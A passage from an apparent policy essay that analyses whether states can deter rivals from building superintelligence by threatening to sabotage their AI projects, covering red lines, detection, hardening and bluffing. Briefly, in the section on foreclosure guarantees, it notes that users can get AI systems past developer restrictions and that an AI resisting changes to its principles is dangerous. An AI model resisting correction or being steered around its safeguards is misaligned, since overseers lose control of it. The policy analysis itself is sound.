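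If the rival's chance of winning a war instead falls by only 5 percentage points a year, the leader can keep the peace by conceding 95 in the first year, 85 in the second and less after that. The leader has reason to make each concession because the rival could still fight if the leader withheld it, so the two states no longer depend on a promise about the distant future.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, which is closer to the second case, but Hendrycks and Khoja fear an intelligence recursion that would produce the first. Fearon's own chapter in the RAND collection weakens the fourth step of the argument. He expects nuclear deterrence to survive superintelligence, and if it does, the rival can still punish the leader after the shift, so the step fails.

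A demand to stop AI development makes the problem worse, because complying shifts the balance of power. Fearon discussed a similar case, the Soviet demand in 1939 for Finnish islands in the Gulf of Finland. The islands were minor, but giving them up would have put the Soviet Union in a better position to demand more. Similarly, a state that halts its frontier AI projects while its rival continues puts the rival in a stronger position to make further demands with each month that passes.

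### What the target gives up

Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr that halting harms a state about as much as being attacked. If the harms really are equal, the state has nothing to lose by carrying on and hoping that the attack never comes or fails.

Obeying a threat and being attacked are probably not quite equally bad for a state. A state that halts keeps its chips, buildings and engineers, can use them for less contentious work, and can start again if the other side cheats. A missile strike could destroy the chips and buildings and kill people, including the engineers. But obeying can sometimes be worse, because a leader who gives in publicly may lose office, while a government can pass off a sabotaged training run as a technical fault.

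Much also depends on what the threatener demands. A state would give up much less by obeying a red line at intelligence recursion than by abandoning its whole programme. But if all further progress turns out to depend on recursion, it would still be giving up the part of the programme that mattered most.

Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that threats can lead to limits on both sides. A state that stops alone loses its programme and falls behind its rival. If both stop, each loses some of the benefits of faster AI but neither falls behind. In the worked example above, stopping was worth −30 to the target, which gave in only when the yearly chance of attack reached about 58 per cent. If mutual limits raised the value of stopping to 20, the target would give in at about 27 per cent.

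Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* applies similar reasoning to a Chinese threat against the United States. If China sabotaged American projects while expanding its own, the United States would probably escalate. But if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on itself, which would make an American slowdown easier to negotiate. American leaders could present the slowdown as a response to their own safety concerns to avoid appearing to submit.

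Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the chance that the United States would back down at about 60 per cent. This assumes that China expects an American superintelligence to disempower it (about 70 per cent likely, in Delaney's view) and that it then does enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months (another 60 per cent). Multiplying the three estimates gives about a 25 per cent chance of the whole sequence. The figures are personal judgements, and the chance of the United States backing down depends in particular on China offering reciprocal limits that would make doing so tolerable.

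### The assurance dilemma

Threateners usually try to make their threats more credible by becoming more powerful. In "Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't" (2024), the political scientist Reid Pauly argues that this creates an assurance dilemma, because the strength that makes a threat believable also makes it harder to believe that the threatener will hold back if the target complies. The target may then expect punishment whatever it does.

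A stronger threat can make a target less likely to stop, because the power behind it also makes stopping look less safe. Suppose a target expects to lose 40 if it defies a threat, and would lose 100 if it stopped and the threatener then exploited its weakness. If it puts the chance of exploitation at 30 per cent, it expects to lose 30 by stopping, so it stops. Now suppose the threatener builds better cyberweapons and a larger lead in AI. The target then expects to lose 60 by defying the threat, but the build-up also convinces it that exploitation is 70 per cent likely. It expects to lose 70 by stopping, so it defies the threat.

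The result would be different if the threatener could make defiance more damaging for its rival without making the rival more afraid of being exploited if it stops. A weapon that can only disable data centres should be better for this than a general lead in AI, because it gives its owner less ability to exploit the rival later. A threatener that races ahead in AI to gain leverage may therefore weaken its assurance more than it strengthens its threat.

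Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro found in "Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances" (2021) that a reputation for restraint makes a state's assurances more believable. Makito Takei concluded from a survey experiment in 2025 that assurances can also be more believable when breaking them would damage the state's reputation. It is unclear whether either finding would hold for superintelligence, because a state that no longer needed other countries' goodwill would have much less to lose from breaking its word.

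The United States does not have a strong reputation for restraint in China. Delaney notes that Washington has sometimes pursued regime change against governments it saw as challenging its core interests. China would therefore hesitate to rely on American goodwill once it could no longer defend itself, and Delaney finds it hard to imagine how the United States could bind itself in advance.

### A model of promised restraint

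Hendrycks and Khoja assume that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest ask whether such trust could be built. In the appendices, they adapt standard models of signalling between states to a two-player game. State A, which represents the United States, is on course for a decisive strategic advantage. State B is a rival that could attack first.

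A is either restrained, in which case it gains nothing by exploiting its advantage, or aggressive, in which case it gains an amount *V*. Only A knows which. The game has three moves:

1. A sends a signal of restraint that costs *m*. When A has to pay depends on the kind of signal.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack costs each side *c* and ends the game.
3. If B has not attacked, A obtains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. B loses *L* if it does, and *L* is greater than *c*.

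The game is about preventing an attack, but it also fits a target deciding whether to obey an American threat. B is then the target, its attack becomes a refusal to stop, and *c* becomes what B expects to lose by refusing. In both cases B must decide whether to leave itself exposed to whatever A does later.

Suppose *V* is 100, *c* is 20 and *L* is 200. A could try to signal restraint by spending money now on something that would be wasteful unless A meant well. A restrained A would pay up to 20 for such a signal, the amount it saves by avoiding a war. An aggressive A would pay up to 120, because it would avoid the war and also get to exploit its advantage. An aggressive A would therefore copy any signal that a restrained A would pay for, so B learns nothing from it.

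Expensive signals usually work the other way. A state that mobilises troops shows that it is willing to fight, because a bluffing state would find the expense too great. When the signal is meant to show restraint, a state that is only pretending has more to gain from being believed than a sincere one, so it is willing to spend more.

A signal works better if A pays only when it breaks its promise. If breaking it costs at least 100, even an aggressive A does no better by exploiting its advantage. B still can't tell which kind of state it faces, but it no longer needs to know. Patell and Guest examine four kinds of signal:

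| Signal | When A pays | Example | Effect on an aggressive A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever A does later | Money spent to show good faith | None, since A can copy it and exploit later |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever A does | Upkeep of a long-term commitment | None, for the same reason |
| Tied hands | Later, only if A breaks its promise | Damage to reputation after a public pledge | Restrains A if the penalty is at least *V* |
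| Reducible cost | Now, but A recovers it by keeping its promise | Assets held by a third party | Restrains A if the sum at stake is at least *V* |

A signal reveals A's character in only one narrow case. An aggressive A must see an unused advantage as a danger in itself, perhaps because B might catch up. If that danger is worse than a war, and the penalty for a broken promise is at least 120, an aggressive A would rather face war at once than send the signal, so only a restrained A sends it. This case assumes that penalties can be even larger than the ones that would restrain A anyway.

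*V* might be enormous if superintelligence allowed its owner to dominate the world, and ordinary damage to reputation would be far too small to match it. Delaney suggests that *V* might be smaller because even a guaranteed victory could harm the winner. Subduing China could divert resources from explosive economic growth, end profitable trade and, if any Chinese warheads survived, endanger American cities. These harms would reduce the net gain from domination and therefore the penalty needed to discourage it.

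Patell and Guest also consider whether A might change. New leaders could take office, or the same ones could become more ambitious as domination became more achievable. If a restrained A has a probability *p* of becoming aggressive and exploiting its advantage, B holds back only while *p* is no greater than *c* / *L*, which is 10 per cent with the numbers above. They argue that this possibility can undo even the arrangement in which a penalty restrains both kinds of state. Their argument needs a further assumption, because a penalty large enough to restrain an aggressive A from the start would also restrain one that became aggressive later. The penalty would fail if the change also made A value domination more.

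The 10 per cent limit assumes a rival that is certain America will gain a decisive advantage, and it becomes less demanding if the rival is unsure. Suppose B thinks there is an even chance that such an advantage is possible, and an even chance that America would get it if so. B then holds back as long as it puts the chance that America would exploit the advantage below 40 per cent. Patell and Guest regard this sort of uncertainty as more realistic than certainty, and a modest improvement in trust might then be enough. The promise may not have to last forever if B expects to catch up eventually.

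The model leaves out some things that matter for threats. An attack by B always ends the game, whereas real sabotage might only delay A and provoke it. A also makes no threats of its own, so A's power cannot add to B's fear as it does in the assurance dilemma.

### Making a promise hard to break

Patell and Guest suggest steps the United States could take soon. It could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, or write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their AI systems to behave. It could also give Congress more control over a first strike, by which they mean an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation.

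The last of these would be difficult under American law. Presidents have ordered strikes without congressional approval, as in Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025. A 2014 bill that never became law would have required consultation before any "significant armed conflict", defined as a combat operation that lasted or was expected to last more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike could take only an afternoon and involve no soldiers. Covert action is even harder to oversee, because the president can limit notice to eight members of Congress, or in some cases delay it.

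Some of these steps could also alarm the rival they were meant to reassure. If the Pentagon announced new oversight for secret weapons derived from AI, Beijing might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready.

A stronger measure would be a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes exploitation difficult or impossible. For example, American AI systems could refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. Delaney describes a version in which they would also block any attempt to build a new AI without this safeguard, though he doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit. The refusal might not hold, because users can still get AI systems to do things that their developers tried to prevent. Even if it did, the government would not need the AI's permission to use weapons that the AI had helped invent. And a system that resists having its principles changed is dangerous if its developers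 got those principles wrong.

The more speculative proposals put something of value at risk. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host would seize or destroy them if America broke its promise. A cash deposit would eventually be returned, and America could then go to war, but this arrangement avoids that problem. However, the chips might be worth little to America if it already had superintelligence, and it might try to take them back by force, though it would at least have to strike the host and its victim at the same time.

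Weapons could also have built-in limits, such as a missile that disables itself if it enters a rival's airspace. The rival would have to be confident that the limits were real and covered enough of the American arsenal to matter. Another option is a mechanism that automatically cuts power to important military data centres after an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a loose precedent, because United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept mechanisms like these today. A superintelligent state is thus least likely to adopt the measures most likely to bind it. Measures that are politically easier mostly help when a rival is already unsure how much it has to fear.

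### The assurances on offer

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM begins with the United States and China formally committing not to attack each other's AI programmes. Washington could make this commitment official doctrine. He also wants the United States to use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that other countries do not think it means to subjugate them. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for pledges alone to solve the problem, and treats the pledges as a basis for further measures.

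The pledge would reassure a state that was hurrying because it feared attack. But it could not supply the assurance that forms the second half of Schelling's threat, because the state making the pledge gives up the threat and does not ask anyone to stop. Mazarr wants the United States to keep investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.

He relies more on resilience, which includes protecting AI infrastructure and keeping the ability to retaliate with a range of tools. This is a more promising answer to the commitment problem than the pledge, because a state that can still retaliate does not need to trust its rival's intentions. Frelinger and Mueller also rely on resilience to deter conflict, and their strategy aims to avoid disrupting American technological progress. Both proposals might make the race less dangerous, but neither would do much to slow it.

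Reciprocal limits come closer to providing the assurance a threat needs, because the state making the threat also stops. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would reject a voluntary halt unless they could detect violations and prevent them from succeeding. In their view, the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections, and inspections make the resulting agreement enforceable. Each side could then punish cheating with sabotage before the other gained an irreversible advantage.

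Verification is difficult to arrange. A state has to let inspectors in before it knows whether the other side will honour the agreement, and what the inspectors learn could help an attacker choose targets. They would also have to establish that a country had no secret AI projects, which is much harder than examining the ones it declares. Delaney warns that each side would feel pressure to break out first if verification were unsound. He thinks sound verification makes a stable agreement more achievable, and that both countries would have an interest in developing verification methods.

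In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI, which commits neither of them to slow down. *Demonstrating Restraint* gives little weight to private diplomatic promises, because an aggressive state can make them as easily as a restrained one. Patell and Guest still see uses for regular meetings. Officials can learn about each other's priorities, find risks both sides want to reduce and negotiate stronger commitments. Repeated contact also helps each side notice if the other's aims are changing, and lets Washington find out whether Beijing believes its assurances while it can still improve them.

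American leaders have meanwhile been promising to stay ahead. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States leads China and "will continue to do so". They also quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Zuckerberg does not speak for the government, but Beijing may not distinguish sharply between American companies and the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

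Such statements may be aimed mainly at voters and investors, and they are compatible with cooperation against shared dangers such as AI-assisted terrorism, but they are hard to reconcile with an offer of mutual limits. A Chinese official who heard an American demand to stop would have good reason to think that the United States intended to keep developing AI, so complying would leave China further behind.

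## Whether the threat can be carried out: red lines, detection and hardening

A target that trusts the threatener to leave it alone may still carry on with the forbidden work if it thinks the threatener would not notice, or could do little about it. The threatener's resolve makes no difference in that case. In April 2025 MIRI took seven conditions for deterrence from standard theory and checked MAIM against each of them:

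| Condition | Does MAIM meet it, on MIRI's analysis? |
|---|---|
| A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | Doubtful, because a state can approach intelligence recursion in small steps |
| The threatener can monitor the red line | No, or at least not from outside |
| The threatener can communicate the red line clearly | Only partly, because its proposers gave examples but no precise definition |
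| The threatener's capability is credible | Doubtful, because sabotage probably only delays a project |
| The threatener's will is credible | Doubtful for open attacks, though starting with small ones might help |
| The threatened cost exceeds what the target could gain | Doubtful, if the cost is a delay and the prize is world dominance |
| The target responds to costs and benefits | Probably, though fear or ambition could make leaders reckless |

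MAIM does best on the last condition. A cautious government might give up a project that rivals would probably sabotage, even if the prize seemed large enough to justify the risk. MIRI considers the lack of a clear, observable red line to be MAIM's main fault. Apart from the threatener's willingness to act, the threat depends on what the threatener can detect and how much damage it can do.

### Intelligence recursion as a red line

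*Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous, from research in which AI only assists people. A September 2026 post by Anthropic shows how hard it would be to apply that distinction. The company reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent six months earlier, but people still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

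OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. More than half of its successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

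Neither company has crossed the proposed line, since neither has fully autonomous research. It is much harder to say what further step would cross it. Suppose staff at an American company must approve each experiment that an AI system proposes. A few months later, only the expensive ones need approval. Later still, staff read a weekly summary and step in when something looks wrong, which happens less and less often. By the end the research is almost entirely autonomous, though the company never changed much from one day to the next. A Chinese official who wanted to justify sabotage would have to explain why one small change crossed the line when the earlier ones had not.

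MIRI calls this salami slicing, and Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* raises the same objection. A threatener could try to avoid the problem by setting a numerical limit, such as half of all research being led by AI. But the measured share would depend on what counts as leading a piece of research, and outsiders know Anthropic's figure only because Anthropic published it. If Beijing threatened to act at 50 per cent, the company would have good reason to stop publishing the figure, or to credit more of the work to people.

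The red line could also come earlier, at the abilities that would make a recursion possible. MIRI sees several difficulties with this. A model that writes better software is usually better at AI research too, so a ban on those abilities would also cover ordinary commercial products. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can add abilities after training by giving it better tools, so a company might cross the line without knowing it.

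A late red line leaves little time to respond. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a scenario in which 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work at about 100 times human pace, and notes that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. At that rate, if a threatening state took three months to confirm a recursion, its rival would make two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress in the meantime. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would last long enough for rivals to disrupt it. They say that if it proved too fast, inspections could help states enforce earlier red lines with wider safety margins.

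### Whether an ambiguous line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Courts likewise enforce duties to behave "reasonably" without a list of reasonable acts. States could start with a vague line and clarify it later, through the talks and small warning attacks that MAIM already includes. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some thresholds, such as "AGI", are too vague to work.

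The comparison with the power grid supports only part of this argument. A rival may not know how much damage to the grid would provoke a nuclear response, but everyone would know that the power had gone out. A government watching a foreign AI company may not know where the red line is or whether the company has reached it. The comparison with courts has a similar weakness, because a judge hears the evidence afterwards and can make both parties accept the ruling.

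A vague red line might keep a cautious government well away from anything that could provoke sabotage. But it also makes a mistaken attack on permitted work more likely. In the earlier example of a threat against speed alone, even a small risk of such an attack made hurrying the better choice.

### What a rival can observe

Arnold doubts that the United States or China can tell how close the other is to superintelligence. Analysts can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms also matter and are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which cost considerably less to develop than frontier models in the United States. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, according to a report Arnold cites. The episode shows that analysts can misjudge what a rival will achieve with a given number of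 chips. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which may need far more hardware than R1 did.

Even a government that knew where every chip was might not know who controlled it or what it was being used for. Brundage, in the RAND collection, says governments can already estimate roughly how much computing power a rival has. Control can be harder to establish, because one country can operate a data centre in another. Outward signs are also unlikely to show whether the chips are doing authorised work. From a satellite, a data centre running thousands of AI systems that do research might look the same as one answering customers' questions.

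Developers also tend to use their newest systems internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh include this delay in their model of competing companies. A recursion could start and finish during the delay, because the AI systems would be working for their developer rather than the public.

Arnold describes two kinds of error. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a rush towards superintelligence, and start sabotage. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design until it was too late to respond. Fear of missing a breakthrough encourages governments to act on false alarms. A government that expects to be attacked as soon as its rival suspects a breakthrough may also decide to attack first, and the rival can reason the same way.

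Arnold thinks China can currently monitor American AI development more easily than the United States can monitor China's, because security at American laboratories is lax and an open society puts more limits on counter-intelligence. Leading Chinese companies reveal a good deal by publishing their models, but their laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate. If he is right, Beijing could make a better-informed threat than Washington could, and a Chinese laboratory would have a better chance of escaping notice than an American one.

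Spying can speed up AI development, because agents who get close enough to judge a laboratory's progress may also be able to steal its methods and help their own country catch up. In a reply to Wildeford and Delaney, Hendrycks suggests that stealing model weights is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. But theft narrows the gap by advancing the thief, so a regime that relied on it would not slow down either state.

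Better security would limit such theft, but it could also weaken the threat. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a sabotage regime largely requires laboratories secure enough to keep their AI from terrorists and other non-state groups, but insecure enough for rival governments to follow their progress and interfere. A company would probably struggle to achieve that level of security on purpose, since a weakness that lets in one country's spies may also let in criminals.

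A target that expects to escape detection has little reason to slow down, even if, as Hendrycks and Khoja reply, the danger comes from the race itself and not from MAIM.

### Using threats to obtain inspections

Inspectors could see much of what satellites and spies miss. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state can't convincingly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a red line unless it can detect the crossing. To do that it would need inspectors, and the rival would let them in only if the threat had already worked.

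One way out that MIRI describes is to threaten targets the threatener can already find, such as ordinary data centres or property unrelated to AI, unless the rival admits inspectors. This would be punishment rather than denial, and much more likely to escalate. States have reason to resist such blackmail, and MIRI warns that any information they did give up would need very close checking. A government with little to hide might still refuse, as Saddam Hussein did before the 2003 war, partly because he feared inspectors would expose Iraq's defences.

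Another option is to draw the red line at something outsiders can observe without permission. MIRI would draw it at making advanced chips, or at gathering chips in data centres large enough for frontier AI. Such data centres are hard to miss, since a 100-megawatt one needs about as much power as Dayton, Ohio, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that satellites would easily find undeclared data centres.

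A line this early would also leave far more time to respond. But it would forbid a large part of the existing AI industry, and MIRI accepts that it would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Many of the data centres already exist, so demanding that their owners give them up or use them differently would be compellence.

Brundage discusses a less drastic method, in which inspectors compare what a country's chips are able to do with what its companies say they did. This works because a chip can do only a finite number of calculations per second. If the chips could perform 100 units of work in a month and the companies could account for 95, a secret project could have used at most 5. Inspectors would still have to decide whether 5 was enough to be dangerous, and better algorithms would keep lowering the safe amount. The method also needs the target's cooperation, so it does not remove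 MIRI's circle. But it makes the first concession smaller, because the target could account for its computing without revealing everything about its models.

### Stopping a project or delaying it

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a rival down. Developers monitor the training of large models closely, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state can rebuild a ruined data centre or move the work to another one.

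MIRI also draws on tabletop exercises in which participants play the governments and companies in an AI race. The American and Chinese sides often sabotage each other in secret, and both then continue at a slower pace. MIRI's author had not yet seen an exercise in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, but admits that the sample is small. The outcomes also depend on what the designers and players already believe about sabotage.

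Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident in sabotage. They also want MAIM only to give states some years to arrange inspections, so a series of delays might be enough.

Suppose a project needs two years of uninterrupted work. If an attack once a year destroys three months of progress, the project takes two and a half years. If the same attack happens every six months, it takes about three and a half. If each six-monthly attack destroys six months of progress, the project never finishes. Whether attacks stop the project or only delay it therefore depends on whether the attacker can keep going. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists this as an open question. The target will probably learn something from each attack, which should make the next one harder.

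The prospect of delay may not deter a government that expects the winner to dominate the world. MIRI thinks the threatener would then have to add punishment, such as attacks on property unrelated to AI, with a much greater risk of war. Delay can also work against restraint if only one side suffers it. If a six-month delay erases the target's lead while the threatener keeps developing its own AI at full speed, the target has a new reason to hurry.

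Iran's attacks in 2026 are the closest precedent for strikes on data centres. Bisnow's *Iran's Data Center Drone Strikes Preview Peril Ahead For Big Tech* calls them the first military attacks on the digital infrastructure of American technology giants. On 1 March, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. Amazon confirmed structural damage and interrupted power, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The Tony Blair Institute's *Iran's Attacks on Digital Infrastructure* (2026) reports that banking apps stopped working across the United Arab Emirates. An Oracle data centre in Dubai was damaged a month later, according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*.

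The strikes show that a state with cheap drones can put commercial data centres out of action, but not that it could halt a frontier AI project, which was not Iran's stated aim. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Iran was also already at war, and the sites were in small Gulf states, whereas a peacetime strike on a data centre inside the United States or China would hit the territory of a nuclear power.

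Such a strike might still have lasting effects. Experts told Axios for *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) that the Pentagon and other American security agencies have little spare capacity to replace lost computing, particularly in wartime. Moving the work elsewhere, as Wildeford and Delaney suggest, requires spare capacity at another site.

### Hardening and hiding

A target that fears sabotage but does not want to stop its AI project can protect its facilities. Building a data centre underground can take three to five times as long as an ordinary one, according to *Superintelligence Strategy*, and insiders or hackers could still damage the project. Brookings also mentions reinforced buildings, jamming and air defences, but warns that they may not reliably stop sustained attacks by swarms of cheap drones or protect the power supply.

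Even if this expense slows the target's research, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, the benefit to the threatener may be temporary, because the threat will have less force once the shelters are finished. The threatener can foresee this, which gives it a reason to act before then.

Suppose a successful attack would save the threatener from a loss of 100, but any attack, successful or not, brings it a loss of 50. Before hardening, an attack has an 80 per cent chance of success, so its expected value is 80 − 50 = 30. Afterwards the chance is 30 per cent, and the expected value is 30 − 50 = −20. The threatener must therefore attack early or not at all, even if it would have preferred to wait for better intelligence. Long construction times increase the risk of an early attack, because the threatener could have several years to watch the shelters being built and decide whether to strike.

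Hendrycks and Khoja say a state would confirm its belligerent intentions if it hardened its projects after repeated warnings while refusing to negotiate. But a government with no plans for a recursion would also want to protect its data centres if a rival had threatened to attack them. Since Iran's strikes, companies in the Gulf have had an ordinary commercial reason to protect theirs. Kreps, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, notes that states assume the worst when they cannot distinguish defensive measures from offensive ones.

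American analysts already recommend or discuss measures that Beijing could misread in this way. Frelinger and Mueller propose resilience in their strategy for RAND. Wildeford and Delaney describe a more aggressive alternative to MAIM, in which the United States hardens its AI projects, hides their progress and commits to massive retaliation. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements. The two strategies have different aims, but a Chinese analyst who saw new defences around an American data centre might not know which one Washington had chosen.

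*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests formal understandings against hardening data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles. That treaty kept each superpower vulnerable to the other's retaliation. But an unprotected data centre would be vulnerable to many more attackers, including smaller states like Iran, and each government would have to accept that risk to reassure its main rival.

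Frontier AI development is difficult to conceal while it needs enormous buildings and power supplies. Wildeford and Delaney think concealment could become easier if developers learn to spread the work over many sites. Even now, a state could leave the building in view if it can hide what the chips inside are doing. It could present a recursion as ordinary commercial research or as a service for customers. This costs far less than digging a shelter, so it diverts much less money from research.

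### Secret build-ups and mistaken attacks

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, modelled what happens when a state can arm in secret. Earlier theories held that large and rapid shifts in power could cause preventive war when they resulted from economic growth, over which neither side had much control. Debs and Monteiro point out that most such shifts come from military investments, which a state can choose not to make. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and there is no war. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to arm and reveal the result only when its rival can no longer stop it. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

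A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this could apply to AI. The target loses 20 by building up in secret and gains 100 if the build-up succeeds. An attack stops any build-up, and the target loses 100 whether or not it was building anything. The threatener loses 100 if a build-up succeeds and 25 if it attacks. If the threatener can detect every build-up, it will attack each one, because it would rather lose 25 than 100. The target therefore builds nothing, and no attack takes place.

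Now suppose the threatener has only a 20 per cent chance of detecting a build-up. The target would gain by building in secret if the threatener attacked only on evidence, but if the target always built, the threatener would always attack. The only stable outcome is for both sides to randomise. The target builds about 29 per cent of the time, and the threatener attacks two-thirds of the time when it finds no evidence. Three-quarters of these attacks without evidence hit a target that was not building.

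Imperfect detection can prevent this. With these numbers, a 40 per cent chance of discovery is enough to make building unprofitable, so the threatener has no reason to attack. But if a threat leads the target to hide its work, and the chance of discovery falls from 50 to 20 per cent, the threat makes a peaceful situation dangerous.

Mistaken attacks are more common when the threatener loses less by attacking. If it loses 10 instead of 25, it will act on weaker suspicions, and 90 per cent of its attacks without evidence hit a target that was building nothing. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states improve their cyberattacks so that they can avoid using missiles. Each cyberattack would probably do less harm than a missile strike, but a government might launch one on much weaker evidence.

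AI is a harder case than the example in one respect, because the example assumes that the threatener never sees false signs of a build-up. Companies buy huge numbers of chips for commercial reasons, so a threatener could easily mistake an ordinary expansion for a bid for dominance. The target would then face attack even if it hid nothing, and staying within the rules would protect it less.

MIRI's earlier red line should make both kinds of mistake less likely, because a large data centre is easier to see than the work inside it. But a ban on frontier data centres forbids more, and a state that cheated could gain ordinary commercial and military benefits as well as a chance at superintelligence. If successful cheating in the example were worth 200 instead of 100, the target would give up building in secret only if the chance of discovery reached 60 per cent.

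## Telling a resolved threat from a bluff

A state might be able to detect and wreck a rival's forbidden AI work, yet decide at the last moment that an attack is not worth the risk of war. The rival has to predict that decision. It may lose its data centres if it wrongly assumes the threat is a bluff, or needlessly abandon or rush its programme if it believes a threat that is one.

### What counts as a bluff

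A threat is a bluff if the threatener, at the time of making it, would not carry it out if the target defied it. Because the definition concerns what the threatener would do, the outcome alone can't settle whether a threat was a bluff. Suppose Washington threatens to disable a Chinese data centre if an intelligence recursion begins there. The recursion begins, and the data centre keeps running. There are several possible explanations:

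- Washington never intended to act, so the threat was a bluff.
- American hackers attacked and failed. The threat was sincere, but Washington lacked the means.
- American intelligence missed the recursion, so Washington did not know that Beijing had defied it.
- Washington intended to act when it made the threat, but dropped it after a war broke out elsewhere or a new president took office.

When nothing visible follows a threat, Beijing might not be able to tell whether it was a bluff, the hackers failed, or a distant war made the threat too hard to carry out. The reason matters for the next threat, because hackers who failed once may succeed later, and a threat set aside during a war could return when the war ends. A successful bluff is just as hard to identify, because a target that obeys never finds out whether the threat would have been carried out.

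Even the threatener may not know whether it would carry out its threat, since its officials can disagree and its leaders can lose their nerve. A target can only estimate the chance that the threatener is resolved.

### Why words carry little information

States may fail to reach a settlement that both would prefer to war because they distrust each other's promises. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that they may also fail because each side knows things about its own strength and willingness to fight that the other doesn't, and each has reason to misrepresent them.

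A state that threatens a rival's AI programme wants the target to expect an attack whether or not one would come. If a bluffer loses nothing by making a threat, it will make one as readily as a resolved state, and the target learns nothing from hearing it. Verbal threats are somewhat informative only because bluffers sometimes stay silent for fear of exposure. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might dismiss a Chinese threat against American AI even if Beijing meant it.

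### Tying hands and sinking costs

After 1945 the United States had to persuade other countries that it would go to war to defend distant interests. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) recounts Schelling's proposal that a state could make such commitments more believable by tying its own hands. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) later distinguished two types of costly signal. Leaders can tie their hands by creating a penalty, usually at home, for failing to follow through, or they can sink costs by paying in advance for an expensive action such as mobilising troops.

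Tying hands can turn a bluff into a real threat. Suppose that attacking a Chinese data centre would leave an American president 20 worse off than letting the matter drop. A threat to attack is then a bluff. But if the president issues a public ultimatum, and backing down would then mean losing 30 in political support, attacking becomes the smaller loss. If backing down would mean losing only 10, the president would still back down, and would be 10 worse off for having issued the ultimatum.

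Sinking costs doesn't change what the threatener prefers to do later, so it can only reveal resolve that already exists. Suppose that moving missile forces into range would raise the chance of the target giving way from 20 to 60 per cent. A bluffer that values the target's compliance at 30 would spend at most 0.4 × 30 = 12 on the move. A resolved state fears the target's AI more, and might value compliance at 60 even after accounting for its option to attack if the target refuses. It would spend up to 24. Only the resolved state would therefore make a deployment that costs 18, so the target could tell the two apart.

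In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either type of signal. Roughly, a signal that gives up or risks little would not persuade the target, who would know that a bluffer could send it too, and one that gives up or risks a lot is not worthwhile for a bluffer. Real targets can't see the threatener's payoffs as clearly as the models assume, and some real actions mix the two types. For example, a public mobilisation uses up money and also makes retreat embarrassing.

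Tying hands is also more dangerous than sinking costs. A leader who has tied their hands may attack over something they would otherwise have tolerated. If the target's leader has publicly promised never to submit, neither side can easily back down.

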